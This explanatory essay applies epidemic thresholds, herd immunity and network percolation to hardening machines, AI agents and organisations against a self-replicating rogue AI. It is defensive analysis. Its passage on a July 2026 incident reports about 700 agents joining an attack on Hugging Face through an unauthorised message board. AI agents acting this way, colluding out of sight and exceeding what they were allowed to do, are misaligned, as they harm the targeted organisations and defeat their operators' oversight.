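# Epidemic thresholds and herd immunity as models for hardening computers and institutions against a rogue AI

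## The reproduction number and the epidemic threshold

A rogue AI is an AI system that runs and acts outside the control of anyone entitled to control it. It could spread by taking over computers, recruiting other AI agents (programs in which an AI model plans and acts through software tools), or moving from one organisation to the next. Epidemiologists have studied this general kind of spread for a century. Their central result is a threshold: an infection dies out when each case causes fewer than one new case on average. If a rogue AI spreads by taking over systems, can defenders harden enough of them that each takeover leads to fewer than one more on average? Hardening a system here means protecting it against takeover through patching, configuration or isolation, or, for an AI agent, through training to reject harmful instructions.

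*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes between people deliberately releasing a self-replicating agent and an agent starting to replicate on its own initiative. In the second case, a growing population of agents would be running on scattered machines, with no single off switch. A threshold would be very useful because defenders would not have to find every copy or make every system impossible to breach. They would need to keep the average number of new copies each copy makes below one.

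### The susceptible-infected-removed model

Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, wanted to know why epidemics stop. Does an epidemic end only when it has run out of people to infect, or can it end while many of them are still there? They sorted a population into susceptible members (x), infected members (y) and removed members (z), who have recovered with immunity or died. With constant rates, the numbers change like this:

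dx/dt = −κxy

dy/dt = κxy − ly

dz/dt = ly

The product xy represents meetings between infected and susceptible members, κ (kappa) is how easily the infection spreads at a meeting, and l is the rate of removal. If l is 0.1 per day, an infection lasts ten days on average.

The threshold follows from the middle equation, which can be written as dy/dt = (κx − l)y. The number of infected members rises only while x is greater than l/κ, which Kermack and McKendrick called the threshold density. In a population of N members, nearly all still susceptible, an epidemic can therefore occur only if κN/l is greater than 1. Epidemiologists now call κN/l the basic reproduction number, R0.

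An epidemic ends before it reaches everybody because it uses up susceptible members. Once x falls below l/κ, an infected member is more likely to recover or die than to infect somebody else, and the epidemic wanes. If there are few initial cases, the share p of the population that the epidemic eventually infects satisfies −ln(1 − p) = R0 × p. This share is about 18% for an R0 of 1.1 and about 80% for an R0 of 2, and it stays below 100% for any finite R0.

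If the number of susceptible people exceeds the threshold by a small number n, an epidemic infects about 2n of them and leaves the susceptible population about n below the threshold. With a threshold of 1,000 and 1,050 susceptible people, for example, about 100 are infected, leaving about 950 susceptible. Kermack and McKendrick also warned that a population close to its threshold can look healthy for years until a slight rise in density or infectivity sets off a large epidemic. Defenders trying to keep a rogue AI below the threshold have the same reason to want a margin.

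The model is crude because it assumes that all members are equally susceptible, that they mix evenly, and that one infection confers complete immunity. When Kermack and McKendrick fitted their curve to plague deaths in Bombay in 1905–06, they warned that none of their assumptions strictly held and that readers should not infer the actual rates from the fit. All three assumptions also fail for computers, so the threshold is best treated as a first approximation to be corrected with more realistic models.

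### What goes into R0

R0 is the average number of new infections that one infected member causes when nobody else is yet protected or infected. It is a product of three factors, which *Statistical Modeling for the Prediction of Infectious Disease Dissemination* sets out in this form:

R0 = contacts per unit of time × probability of success per contact × time until removal

Suppose a compromised server tries to infect 20 others a day, succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and runs for five days before somebody cleans it. Its R0 is 20 × 0.01 × 5 = 1, which is the epidemic threshold. Halving any one of these factors lowers R0 to 0.5.

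The units of time cancel, so R0 is the number of new cases per existing case. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) corrects the common misreading that R0 measures how fast an outbreak spreads. At an R0 of 2, the tenth generation has about 1,000 cases, whether a generation takes an hour or a month. R0 also doesn't measure severity, because even an outbreak that stops after three takeovers may have reached three hospitals.

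More important for the argument about AI, R0 depends on the population as well as the infection. Textbooks often give measles an R0 of 12 to 18, but Delamater and colleagues trace those values to American data from 1912–1928 and English and Welsh data from 1944–1979, and they cite a 2017 review whose feasible values run from 3.7 to 203.3. R0 varies partly because the rate of contact, one of its three factors, differs from place to place. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the R0 of AI agents as a property of a deployment that has to be estimated there, and cautions against reading it off a benchmark. A particular model therefore has no R0 of its own, and a laboratory test of how often one AI system manages to take over another supplies at most one of the three factors, the probability of transmission per contact.

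Once some members are hardened or already infected, the right measure of spread is the reproduction number R rather than R0. In an evenly mixed population where a share s is still susceptible, R = s × R0. Vaccination and hardening lower R but leave R0 unchanged, because R0 is defined for a population without protection. R can also fall because the infection runs short of targets, which does not mean the defence has succeeded. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports such a fall in experiments with groups of AI agents, where the average number of others each infected agent infects drops below 1 as the pool of uninfected agents shrinks.

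### The threshold as a branching process

Differential equations suit large numbers. They describe the beginning of an outbreak badly, when there is one case and luck decides a good deal. For that stage the usual tool is a branching process, which works like a family tree: each case independently produces a random number of new cases, R on average, and each new case does the same. (The kinship is historical as well. Demographers used R0 to count offspring before epidemiologists borrowed it.)

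If an outbreak starts with one case and each case infects R others on average, generation n has Rⁿ cases on average. A generation that is not empty has at least one case, so the probability that generation n has any cases is at most Rⁿ. If R is below 1, Rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the outbreak is certain to end. If R is above 1, the average grows without limit and the outbreak has some chance of never ending, although it may still die out by chance in its first few generations. If R is exactly 1, the outbreak eventually dies out, except in the artificial case where every case infects exactly one other, but the average total number of cases is infinite.

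An outbreak below the threshold is called subcritical, and its mean size follows from adding up the generations:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The sum, which includes the first case, is 2 cases at R = 0.5, 10 at 0.9, and 100 at 0.99. Wu and colleagues use the same sum in matrix form for populations that mix several kinds of agent. An R just below one can still allow large outbreaks. Raising R by a tenth, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the mean outbreak from a single introduction ten times larger. Defenders who estimate R at 0.95, plus or minus 0.1, do not know whether they have contained the outbreak, because R could be as high as 1.05.

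### Why removal is indispensable

Hardening mainly reduces the chance that each contact succeeds. It is not enough on its own, because R0 also depends on a third factor, the time until removal. In R0 = κN/l, the removal rate l is in the denominator, so R0 grows without limit as l approaches zero. *The Failure of R0* (Li, Blakeley and Smith, 2011) gives the simplest version, β/μ, where β represents transmission and μ is the rate at which infected members die. This ratio has no finite value when μ = 0.

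Suppose better defences let only one in 10,000 of the attempts by the server described above succeed. If each infected machine is removed after five days, R0 is 0.01 and the outbreak soon ends. Without removal, the server still makes 20 attempts a day and takes over another machine every 500 days on average, and each new machine does the same. The R0 of 0.01 no longer applies, because it assumed that each infection lasts five days. Better defences slow the spread, but it continues as long as infected machines can reach a susceptible one. Only a target with no usable flaw stays safe however often the attacker tries.

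Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, reach the same conclusion from ecology. In their model of AI systems that act independently, a population grows when the probability that an attempt succeeds is greater than the fraction of systems lost per attempt period divided by the number of systems each success adds. If no systems are lost, any probability above zero is enough. The losses they consider are ordinary ones, such as spent computing budgets, expired credentials, revoked permissions and detection.

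A human infection ends when the host recovers or dies. *R0: Host Longevity Matters* accounts for this by counting new infections only up to a finite maximum duration. A compromised machine has no immune system and may run for years, so it can keep spreading the infection until somebody cleans it, shuts it down or quarantines it, or, in the case of an AI agent, until the agent corrects itself.

Removal also has to last. The susceptible-infected-removed model takes it to be permanent, which fits a machine that its owner has cleaned and patched. A machine that its owner merely restarts with the same flaw can fall again the next day. For such populations there is a variant, the susceptible-infected-susceptible or SIS model:

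dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

Here I is the number infected, β the rate of transmission and γ the rate of removal. The threshold is the same as before, β/γ greater than 1, but above it the infection persists instead of dying out. The number infected settles at N(1 − γ/β), so at an R0 of 2 half the population is infected at any given time.

AI agents fit this variant well, since resetting an agent's session gives it no lasting immunity. *AgentWorm* (2026) applies the SIS model to them, assuming each agent has five active contacts per cycle. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, R0 is between 21 and 32. If they clean half, between 37% and 58% of agents remain infected. By the same formula, operators would have to clean roughly two thirds to four fifths of infected agents per cycle to get below the threshold. These figures are projected from the success rate of single steps to a hypothetical,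 evenly connected population, and they depend heavily on the assumed five contacts. Still, they show how high the removal rate must be when contacts often succeed.

### Herd immunity

Hardening one system also helps its neighbours, because a system that does not catch the infection does not pass it on. This protection of unhardened systems is called herd immunity. Robertson (2025), in *The great balancing debate*, notes that the term can also mean the degree of immunity in a population, or the threshold at which an infection recedes. Robertson adds that epidemiologists argued during the COVID-19 pandemic over whether the term describes a result of infection or of vaccination.

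The origin of the phrase is also disputed. Robertson's earlier *Of Mice and Schoolchildren* (2021) traces the concept to American veterinary scientists of the late nineteenth century. The bacteriologist Graham Wilson, however, told the epidemiologist Paul Fine that he remembered it coming up in a conversation over tea. Fine reports this in a short appreciation of Wilson's best-known experiment.

Topley and Wilson (1923) made herd immunity famous with *The Spread of Bacterial Infection. The Problem of Herd-Immunity*, but their experiment complicates the idea. They passed infected mice through cages that held different mixtures of vaccinated and unvaccinated animals. The bacterium killed 70% of the mice in a cage of 30 unvaccinated animals and none in a fully vaccinated cage. In a cage with 15 of each, it killed 40% of the vaccinated mice and 67% of the unvaccinated ones, which had therefore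 gained almost nothing from their vaccinated neighbours. Imperfect protection in a population still above its threshold would be expected to produce this result, and hardened systems in a badly defended network could fail the same way. The evidence is thin, though. The infection did not spread at all in two other mixed cages, which Topley and Wilson set aside, and they called their own conclusions tentative.

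*The spread of bacterial infection, the problem of herd immunity* ends with the question of how a given quantity of resistance should be distributed to prevent an epidemic. According to Fine (2005), Klaus Dietz supplied part of an answer half a century later. If immunity lasts and people mix at random, the share to immunise is one minus the reciprocal of R0, which is half the population at an R0 of 2. An uncontrolled epidemic with the same R0 infects 80% before it stops, so waiting for infection to create the immunity means that far more people are infected than would have needed immunising beforehand.

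### What counts as one infection

These formulas can be used only after someone decides what to count. For machines, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) strictly defines self-replication as an agent putting a complete, working replica of itself on another machine without human supervision. This definition leaves out machines that a rogue AI controls from elsewhere and uses for further attacks. Crawley and Tanaka count active AI systems instead of machines, including existing systems that the population recruits. Copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) adds to their count only if it produces another active system that can help add more. Their test works for all three populations: a takeover counts as an infection if it can lead to another.

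| | Machines | Running AI agents | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One infection | A computer that the rogue AI runs on or controls, and can attack others from | An active agent session that has turned rogue and can influence others | An organisation where the rogue AI has enough access to attack another one |
| Contact | An attempt to enter another computer | A message, file or stored note that another agent reads | A connection to a supplier, customer or partner |
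| Success | The attempt gives control | The reader adopts the harmful plan | Access carries over into the second organisation |
| Removal | Cleaning, quarantine or shutdown | Reset, shutdown or self-correction | Eviction from every system and replacement of stolen credentials |

The number of infections depends on whether the model counts agents or organisations. In July 2026 agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood, which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. That is up to 700 infections if the model counts agents, but at most two, OpenAI and Hugging Face, if it counts organisations. An R estimated for agents cannot be applied to organisations, or vice versa.

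Even the count of 700 is not enough to estimate the reproduction number, R, because investigators would also have to establish which agents drew in which others. Wu and colleagues point out that the agents may have converged on the board through a hidden channel, common inputs or independent discovery. Agents that turned rogue independently would be separate first cases, with no transmission between them.

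## How much of a population must be protected

Once defenders have decided what counts as an infection and have an estimate of R0, they can work out how much of the population to harden. Suppose that hardening is perfect and that a share c of the population has it. The susceptible share is then 1 − c, so

R = (1 − c) × R0

The critical coverage is the value of c at which R equals 1:

c = 1 − 1/R0

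At an R0 of 4, each case would infect four others in an unprotected population. If three quarters of the population is hardened, three of those four infections are prevented and each case infects only one other. This is Dietz's rule, although *Herd Immunity* (Fine, Eames and Heymann, 2011) traces it to C. E. G. Smith in 1970, five years before Dietz. The rule holds only if both protection and mixing are random.

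The share of the population that can safely stay unhardened is 1/R0, or one-fifth at an R0 of 5 and one-fifteenth at an R0 of 15.

Coverage below the critical level still helps. At an R0 of 2, hardening a quarter of the members lowers the starting R to 1.5, and the epidemic infects about 58% of the unhardened members instead of 80%. Hardening 40% of the members lowers that share to about 31%. Indirect protection can also be large in practice. Fine and colleagues report that after newer vaccines against pneumococcal and Haemophilus infections were introduced, people too old to have received them accounted for between one third and two thirds of the total fall in disease in some populations.

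*Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* defines herd immunity as the state in which R falls below 1 with no cut in contacts. For computers, this would mean that machines could stay connected, though unhardened ones would be as easy to take over as before if an attacker reached them.

### Imperfect protection

Real hardening sometimes fails. If it prevents a share E of infections in the members that have it, then R = (1 − cE) × R0, and the critical coverage becomes

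c = (1 − 1/R0)/E

| R0 | Critical coverage, perfect hardening | Critical coverage, E = 0.9 | R if every member is hardened, E = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 89% | 0.5 |
| 15 | 93% | 104% (impossible) | 1.5 |

At an R0 of 15, hardening that works 90% of the time cannot contain the infection even if every member of the population is hardened. Full coverage is enough only when R0 is below 1/(1 − E), where E is the efficacy of the hardening. That limit is 10 at 90% efficacy and 100 at 99%. A defender facing a very contagious attack therefore has to consider how well the hardening works before deciding how widely to apply it.

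*Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* applies the formula to outbreaks among people who inject drugs in 16 US states. It estimates R0 from the first phase of each outbreak, before mass vaccination could affect it, then calculates 1 − 1/R0 and divides the result by a vaccine efficacy of 95%.

If the critical coverage exceeds 100%, defenders can add another layer of protection. Two measures that each stop 90% of infections together stop 99% if they fail independently, which lowers the critical coverage at an R0 of 15 to 94%. The standard oral polio vaccine gave weak protection in India, so health authorities there similarly gave children up to 20 doses and brought in vaccines aimed at a single strain. Defenders can also lower R0. Halving the time until removal cuts an R0 of 15 to 7.5, and hardening with 90% efficacy then works at 96% coverage.

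Another option is to make hardened members less infectious. Fine and colleagues define effectiveness as the reduction in transmission both to and from vaccinated people. Suppose that a hardened machine is one-tenth as likely to be taken over and, if taken over, infects half as many others because its owner restricts its outgoing connections. It then contributes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 times as much to the spread as an unhardened machine, so hardening is 95% effective. At an R0 of 15, the critical coverage is then 98%, which is hard to reach but possible.

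This distinction also separates measures that help others from measures that help only the owner. A vaccine that prevented illness but didn't reduce infection or infectiousness would create no herd immunity. Backups are the equivalent for computers, since they let a company recover from an attack without making the attack less likely to spread. Researchers have also proposed malaria vaccines that block the parasite inside the mosquito, which would protect other people but do nothing directly for the person vaccinated. Similarly, blocking a machine's outgoing connections protects other machines but does nothing directly for its owner, who therefore has little reason to pay for it.

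### All-or-nothing and leaky protection

An efficacy of 90% can mean two things. All-or-nothing protection makes 90% of hardened members immune, however often they are exposed, and leaves the other 10% unprotected. Leaky protection leaves every hardened member vulnerable but cuts the chance of infection from each exposure by 90%. Edlefsen (2014) concludes in *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate* that leaky protection is less effective for those who face more exposures.

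A software patch is close to all-or-nothing. If it closes the only flaw that an attack uses, the attack always fails on machines where the patch installed properly and can still succeed on the rest. Training an AI agent to reject harmful instructions is more likely to be leaky, because an agent that rejects one message may accept the next. Many defences will fall between these two types. *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response* describes a range between them that includes "leaky-or-nothing" vaccines, which give some people partial protection and others none. A filter that misses some attacks, and that half of all organisations forget to switch on, would work the same way.

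The difference between leaky and all-or-nothing protection does not affect R as long as each member faces only one exposure. *The Interaction between Seasonality and Pulsed Interventions against Malaria* ignores it for that reason when calculating the reproduction number. The difference matters when the infection keeps circulating. *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* finds that both kinds of vaccine reduce susceptibility equally at first, but that people with leaky protection can be exposed repeatedly, and more of them eventually catch the infection.

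An epidemic can be much larger under leaky protection than under all-or-nothing protection. *Quantifying indirect and direct vaccination effects arising in the SIR model* gives an equation for the final size of an epidemic under leaky protection. In the impossible case from the table, R0 is 15, efficacy is 90% and every member is hardened, so R starts at 1.5 under either kind of protection. With all-or-nothing protection, only a tenth of the population can catch the infection, and the epidemic infects 5.8% of the population, compared with 58% under leaky protection.

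### What retries do

An attacker can also try the same host repeatedly. If the host resists each independent attempt with probability 0.9, it survives n attempts with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.59 for five attempts, 0.35 for ten and 0.12 for twenty.

Retries lower the efficacy, E, in the formula. Suppose that an unhardened host always falls to the first attempt and that every infected host tries each of its targets ten times. Hardening that stops 90% of attempts then prevents only 35% of infections. With an E of 0.35, full coverage can contain an R0 of about 1.5 at most. An R0 of 2 could be contained with 56% coverage if each target faced a single attempt, but with ten attempts even full coverage is not enough.

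To survive ten attempts with probability 0.9, a host has to resist each one with probability 0.99. To survive a thousand, it has to resist each with probability 0.9999. Limiting the number of attempts may be easier than improving resistance that much. A host that resists each attempt with probability only 0.9, but blocks the sender after three failed attempts, survives with probability 0.73 if the attacker cannot come back under another name.

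All this assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often are not. An attacker who sends the same exploit to a patched machine ten times fails ten times. Rewording a request to an AI agent probably makes each attempt closer to independent, though an agent that has recognised one version may well recognise the others. Testers can check for independence by attacking the same hardened hosts several times. If protection is all-or-nothing, all the hosts that will fall do so at the first attempt, whereas if it is leaky, about a tenth of the remaining hosts fall in each round. The result after one attempt per host is 90% in both cases, so a defender facing a persistent attacker cannot get the right E from such a test.

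### Measles as a real case

Measles is the standard example of an infection with a high R0 and a very good vaccine. KFF's *Measles Elimination Status* (2025), from an American health policy organisation, uses the textbook R0 of 12 to 18 and puts the efficacy of two doses at 97%. With these values, the formula gives a critical coverage of 94.5% to 97.4%.

The usual target for measles vaccination is 95% coverage. With a vaccine that is 97% effective, this makes about 92% of people immune, which is enough only if R0 is below about 12.7. *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage*, which covers Europe, assumes a slightly lower efficacy of 95% and reports that two-dose coverage must be 88% at an R0 of 6 and almost 100% at an R0 of 19. Above an R0 of 20, even full coverage would not be enough. Delamater and colleagues cite an even wider range of feasible R0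 values for measles. The critical coverage is therefore uncertain by more than the few percentage points that health authorities argue over, even though doctors have studied measles for a century.

Recent US measles figures show what happens near the threshold. The share of kindergarten children with both doses fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26, according to KSL's *Tracking measles cases in the United States* (2026). About 280,000 had no proof of both doses, according to *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) withdrew measles elimination status from the United States, Mexico and Bolivia. According to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026), it did so because the same strain had been circulating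 in each country without a break for at least 12 months.

When a population has to be almost completely hardened, a small drop in coverage causes a large rise in R. A fall of less than three percentage points raises the unprotected share of these children, including those in whom the vaccine fails, from 7.7% to 10.4%. R rises by the same proportion, about a third.

The loss of status is only limited evidence that the formula predicts well. With an R0 of 15, it gives an R of about 1.6 at the recent coverage, but it also gives 1.15 at the earlier coverage, when the United States still had measles under control. With an R0 of 12, the earlier value would be 0.92. Kindergarten coverage is also only a rough guide to immunity in the whole population, which includes adults who have had measles. Outbreak responses lower R too, by reducing contacts and adding protection where the infection is spreading.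 During a large outbreak in New York in 2018–19, KFF notes, the authorities gave 60,000 doses in a few months, closed schools where measles was spreading and kept unvaccinated children at home.

Keeping coverage high gets harder as an infection becomes rare. Fine and colleagues describe this with game theory. Close to critical coverage, a person who skips vaccination runs little risk, so anyone who considers only their own interests has a reason to leave vaccination to others. A company deciding whether to pay for hardening against an attack it has never seen would be in much the same position. Partly for such reasons, and partly because real thresholds are so uncertain, Fine and colleagues advise managers of vaccination programmes to aim for 100% coverage, even though nobody ever reaches it.

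### Clusters of the unprotected

New York's outbreak began in close-knit communities with low vaccination rates, even though national coverage was around the 95% target. An infection's spread depends on how many of the people around each case are vaccinated, rather than on the national average.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect is. Take 100 large organisations of equal size, an R0 of 5 and perfect hardening, so that critical coverage is 80%. If every organisation hardens 90% of its machines and machines mix evenly, R is 0.5. Now suppose that 90 organisations harden everything and ten harden nothing. Average coverage is still 90%. But if a share w of each machine's contacts stays inside its own organisation and the rest are random, an infected machine in one of the ten unhardened organisations causes

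5 × [w + 0.1 × (1 − w)]

new infections at first. With w at one half, that is 2.75. R passes 1 as soon as w exceeds about 11%. Most machines in a company network probably have a larger share of their contacts inside it, so an average of 90% would offer little reassurance here.

The outbreak would stay mostly in the ten organisations, since the hardened ones are immune. That is still a serious failure if the aim is to stop a rogue AI from establishing itself anywhere, and the infection could spread from there to unhardened machines elsewhere. PAHO's *Measles deaths down 88% since 2000, but cases surge* reports that imported cases in Canada reached under-vaccinated communities and led to sustained transmission. As a result, the country lost its measles elimination status in 2025. PAHO therefore asks for 95% coverage in every community, not just on average.

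In the United States, coverage ranges from 75.2% of kindergarten children in Idaho to 98.9% in West Virginia. If R0 is 15 and people mix evenly within each state, R is about 4 in Idaho and 0.6 in West Virginia.

American case counts also suggest that unvaccinated people are clustered. If vaccinated and unvaccinated people mixed evenly, a population with 92.4% coverage and a 97% effective vaccine would have about a quarter of its cases among the vaccinated, because there are so many of them. *United States measles cases 2026*, which relays CDC counts, gives 5,182 cases up to 5 November, of which only 2% were in people with two doses. Clustering would produce such a gap, but so would a vaccine that is more than 97% effective. The comparison is also rough, because the counts combine unvaccinated people with those of unknown status and 41% of the cases were in adults.

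Counting doses can hide clusters of unvaccinated people. Fine and colleagues recall that in the smallpox campaign, the same people often received several unnecessary vaccinations while others were repeatedly missed. Some mass campaigns record only the total number of doses given. Counting installed patches would be the equivalent mistake in computing, since well-managed machines receive every patch and a forgotten server receives none. Defenders need to know how many machines exist and which are unprotected.

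### Mixed populations

Clusters are one way in which members of a population differ in whom they infect, and such differences can make a single R0 calculated from average behaviour badly wrong. The standard tool for handling them is the next-generation matrix, which Odo Diekmann and colleagues introduced in 1990. It is a table with one entry for each pair of types of member, giving the average number of the second type that one infected member of the first type infects. R is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, which is the factor by which cases multiply from one generation to the next once the mix of types has stopped changing.

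Wu and colleagues write such a matrix for AI agents built on different models. Each entry is the rate at which an infected agent of one type passes material to agents of another type, times the probability that the recipient adopts it, divided by the rate at which infected agents of the first type recover or are contained. These are the same three factors as in R0, applied to each pair of agent types.

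An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose that some machines have a GPU (the kind of chip that runs most large AI models) and others do not, and that a rogue AI running on a GPU machine can attack many more targets. The average numbers of new infections are:

| | GPU machines infected | Ordinary machines infected |
|---|---|---|
| By one infected GPU machine | 0.2 | 6 |
| By one infected ordinary machine | 0.2 | 0.4 |

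Start with one infected GPU machine and six infected ordinary ones. Together they infect 0.2 + 6 × 0.2 = 1.4 GPU machines and 6 + 6 × 0.4 = 8.4 ordinary ones. Both numbers have grown by a factor of 1.4 and the mix is still one to six, so R is 1.4. For a matrix with two types, the same answer comes from solving

(R − 0.2) × (R − 0.4) = 6 × 0.2

and taking the larger solution.

Neither type could sustain the infection alone, because each GPU machine infects an average of only 0.2 other GPU machines and each ordinary machine only 0.4 other ordinary ones. The outbreak grows because GPU machines infect many ordinary ones, a few of which infect GPU machines in turn. Using the average for all machines would underestimate the coverage needed. If one machine in ten has a GPU, the average machine causes 1.16 new infections, and the simple formula gives 14% coverage, half of what is needed, because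 GPU machines are more common among the infected than in the population. Fine and colleagues warn of the same error in human populations, where well-connected groups that mix mostly among themselves raise R0 above the value for average behaviour.

If defenders harden machines evenly, every entry in the matrix shrinks by the same proportion and the critical coverage is 1 − 1/1.4, or 28.6%. If they harden only GPU machines, only the entries for GPU machines infected shrink. Let x be the share of GPU machines left unhardened. R falls to 1 when

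(1 − 0.2x) × (1 − 0.4) = 6 × 0.2x

which gives x = 0.455. The coverage needed under each plan is as follows, assuming perfect hardening and a GPU in one machine in ten:

| Machines hardened | Share of that group | Share of all machines |
|---|---|---|
| All machines evenly | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| GPU machines only | 54.5% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary machines only | 47.4% | 42.6% |

Hardening just over half of the GPU machines therefore does as much as hardening five times as many machines at random. If hardening is 90% effective, the share of GPU machines that must be hardened rises to 61%, or 6.1% of all machines. Defenders could also separate the two groups better without hardening any machines. If each infected ordinary machine infected 0.08 GPU machines instead of 0.2, R would fall to 1 with no other change.

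Fine and colleagues give a similar example with people. If each high-risk case infects five other high-risk people and each low-risk case infects one other low-risk person, R0 is 5 and random vaccination has to reach 80% of the population to keep the infection from growing. Vaccinating 80% of the high-risk group alone would be enough. They add that the people at greatest risk are often the least likely to be vaccinated, so reaching them takes extra resources. Targeting is even more effective in networks with a few very large hubs.

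How well targeting works depends on the accuracy of the matrix, which is hard to measure. Researchers have used questionnaires to estimate how often people of different ages meet, but Fine and colleagues consider a full contact matrix impractical or even impossible to obtain in some cases. Wu and colleagues did not measure their matrix for AI agents and state that doing so would require experiments on whole groups of monitored agents.

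An error in one entry can make the plan fail. Suppose that an infected ordinary machine infects 0.8 other ordinary machines instead of 0.4. R rises only from 1.4 to 1.6, and hardening spread evenly across all machines has to cover 39% of them instead of 28.6%. But defenders who harden only GPU machines would have to harden 84% of them instead of 54.5%. If the entry is 1 or more, ordinary machines can keep the infection going on their own, and hardening every GPU machine would not stop it.

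## Networks with highly connected hubs

The GPU example had two types of machine, but real networks vary much more. A laptop may exchange data with a handful of other machines, while a login server deals with thousands. A member's degree, d, is its number of contacts, and a hub is a member whose degree is far above average. A few hubs can push R above 1 even if the network's average member has too few contacts to sustain an infection. If defenders can find the hubs, hardening the right 3% of a network can achieve as much as hardening 65% of it at random.

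### Percolation

In *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, Newman (2002) starts with a network in which each member has a given number of links, called its degree, but the links are otherwise random. Infection travels only along links, and the transmissibility, T, is the probability that an infected member infects a given contact before being removed. If a compromised machine has a 1% chance per day of taking over a given contact, and its owner cleans it after five days, T is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05. If nobody ever cleans it, T rises to 1.

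An infection crosses each link with probability T, so an outbreak can be modeled by keeping each link with that probability and erasing the rest. The outbreak then reaches all the members still connected to the first case, and only those. Physicists call this problem percolation. When T is low, the network breaks into small fragments and every outbreak is small. As T rises, the fragments join up. At the percolation threshold, one connected piece forms whose size is of the same order as the whole network's, and a large epidemic becomes possible.

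To find the threshold, follow the infection along a link. A member with 100 links is at the end of 100 times as many links as a member with one, so the infection is 100 times as likely to arrive there. In general, the chance of arriving at a member is proportional to its degree d. From there, d − 1 links lead onwards, because one link leads back to where the infection came from. Averaging d − 1 with these chances as weights gives the number of onward links per infected member:

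(mean(d²) − mean(d)) / mean(d)

The infection crosses each of these links with probability T, so R is T times this number. R equals 1 when

T = mean(d) / (mean(d²) − mean(d))

Hardening removes nodes instead of links, but the mathematics is almost the same. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000) found in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* that when nodes fail at random, a network breaks into small disconnected pieces once the surviving share drops to mean(d)/(mean(d²) − mean(d)). Callaway, Newman and colleagues (2000) derived the same result by another method in *Network robustness and fragility*, and also solved the case where nodes and links both fail, in which the two surviving shares multiply. Random hardening with coverage c therefore multiplies R by 1 − c, and the critical coverage is still 1 − 1/R, where R is the value before any hardening.

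### Why a hub counts twice

A hub has more contacts that can infect it and more that it can infect, which is why the formula contains the square of the degree.

Take a network in which 95% of nodes have 4 contacts, 5% have 100, and T is 0.05. The mean degree is 8.8 and the mean of the squared degrees is 515.2, so

R = 0.05 × (515.2 − 8.8) / 8.8 = 2.9

If every node had the average 8.8 contacts, R would be 0.05 × 7.8 = 0.39. Defenders who knew only the average would conclude that the infection could not spread.

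The hubs make up 5% of the nodes but 57% of the link endpoints. A hub that catches the infection passes it to an average of 4.95 further nodes, compared with 0.15 for an ordinary node.

A randomly chosen first case infects only 0.44 others on average, because it is probably an ordinary node. Solving Newman's equations for this network gives an 11% chance of a large epidemic if the infection starts at an ordinary node and a 95% chance if it starts at a hub. Several introductions could therefore die out even in a network that is well above its threshold. These percentages assume that every infected node stays infected for the same length of time. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* finds that when infectious periods vary, Newman's method still gives the right threshold and final size but not the right probability of an epidemic.

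Hubs also limit how far an epidemic goes. In an evenly mixed population, an epidemic with an R0 of 2.9 infects 93% of members. In this network, a large epidemic infects about 15% of the nodes, because it infects the hubs early and then has few well-connected nodes left to spread it. But that 15% includes 95% of the hubs. If the hubs are the login servers, the damage would be far out of proportion to the number of nodes infected.

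The formula assumes that nodes link to each other without regard to degree, so 57% of a hub's contacts are other hubs. If ordinary nodes linked only to hubs, all degrees could stay the same while 24% of a hub's contacts were other hubs. R would then be 1.55 instead of 2.9. Defenders could achieve part of this reduction by cutting unnecessary connections between important servers, which would also lower the servers' degrees.

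### When the threshold vanishes

In many networks, the degrees roughly follow a power law, meaning that the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to 1/dᵃ for some exponent a. Such networks are called scale-free. When a is between 2 and 3, the mean degree approaches a fixed value as the network grows, but the mean squared degree rises without limit because larger networks have larger hubs. The epidemic threshold therefore tends to zero.

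Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, discovered this while trying to explain why some computer viruses persisted for months but stayed rare. They analysed reports of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Most vanished within two months, but those that survived had characteristic lifetimes of roughly 6 to 14 months, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. In the standard model, a virus either dies out quickly or infects a substantial share of machines, unless its rate of spread is just above the threshold, and it seemed unlikely that this was true of every surviving virus.

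Their explanation was that the network had no threshold. They used the SIS model, in which a cleaned machine can be reinfected, and defined the spreading rate as the rate of infection along one link divided by the rate of removal. In simulated scale-free networks of up to 8.5 million nodes, they found no spreading rate below which the infection always died out, but at low rates it infected very few nodes. For a network with an average of six links per node and an exponent of 3, their approximate formula gives about 0.25% of nodes infected at a spreading rate of 0.05. In an evenly connected network with the same average, the infection would die out at any rate below 0.17.

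This explanation fits the data but is hard to confirm, because Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani did not measure the links that the viruses used. They assumed that email contacts form a network similar to the internet. They also suggested that the viruses' long lifetimes depended more on how people adopted protective measures than on when antivirus software became available. Slow adoption might explain much of the persistence even without hubs.

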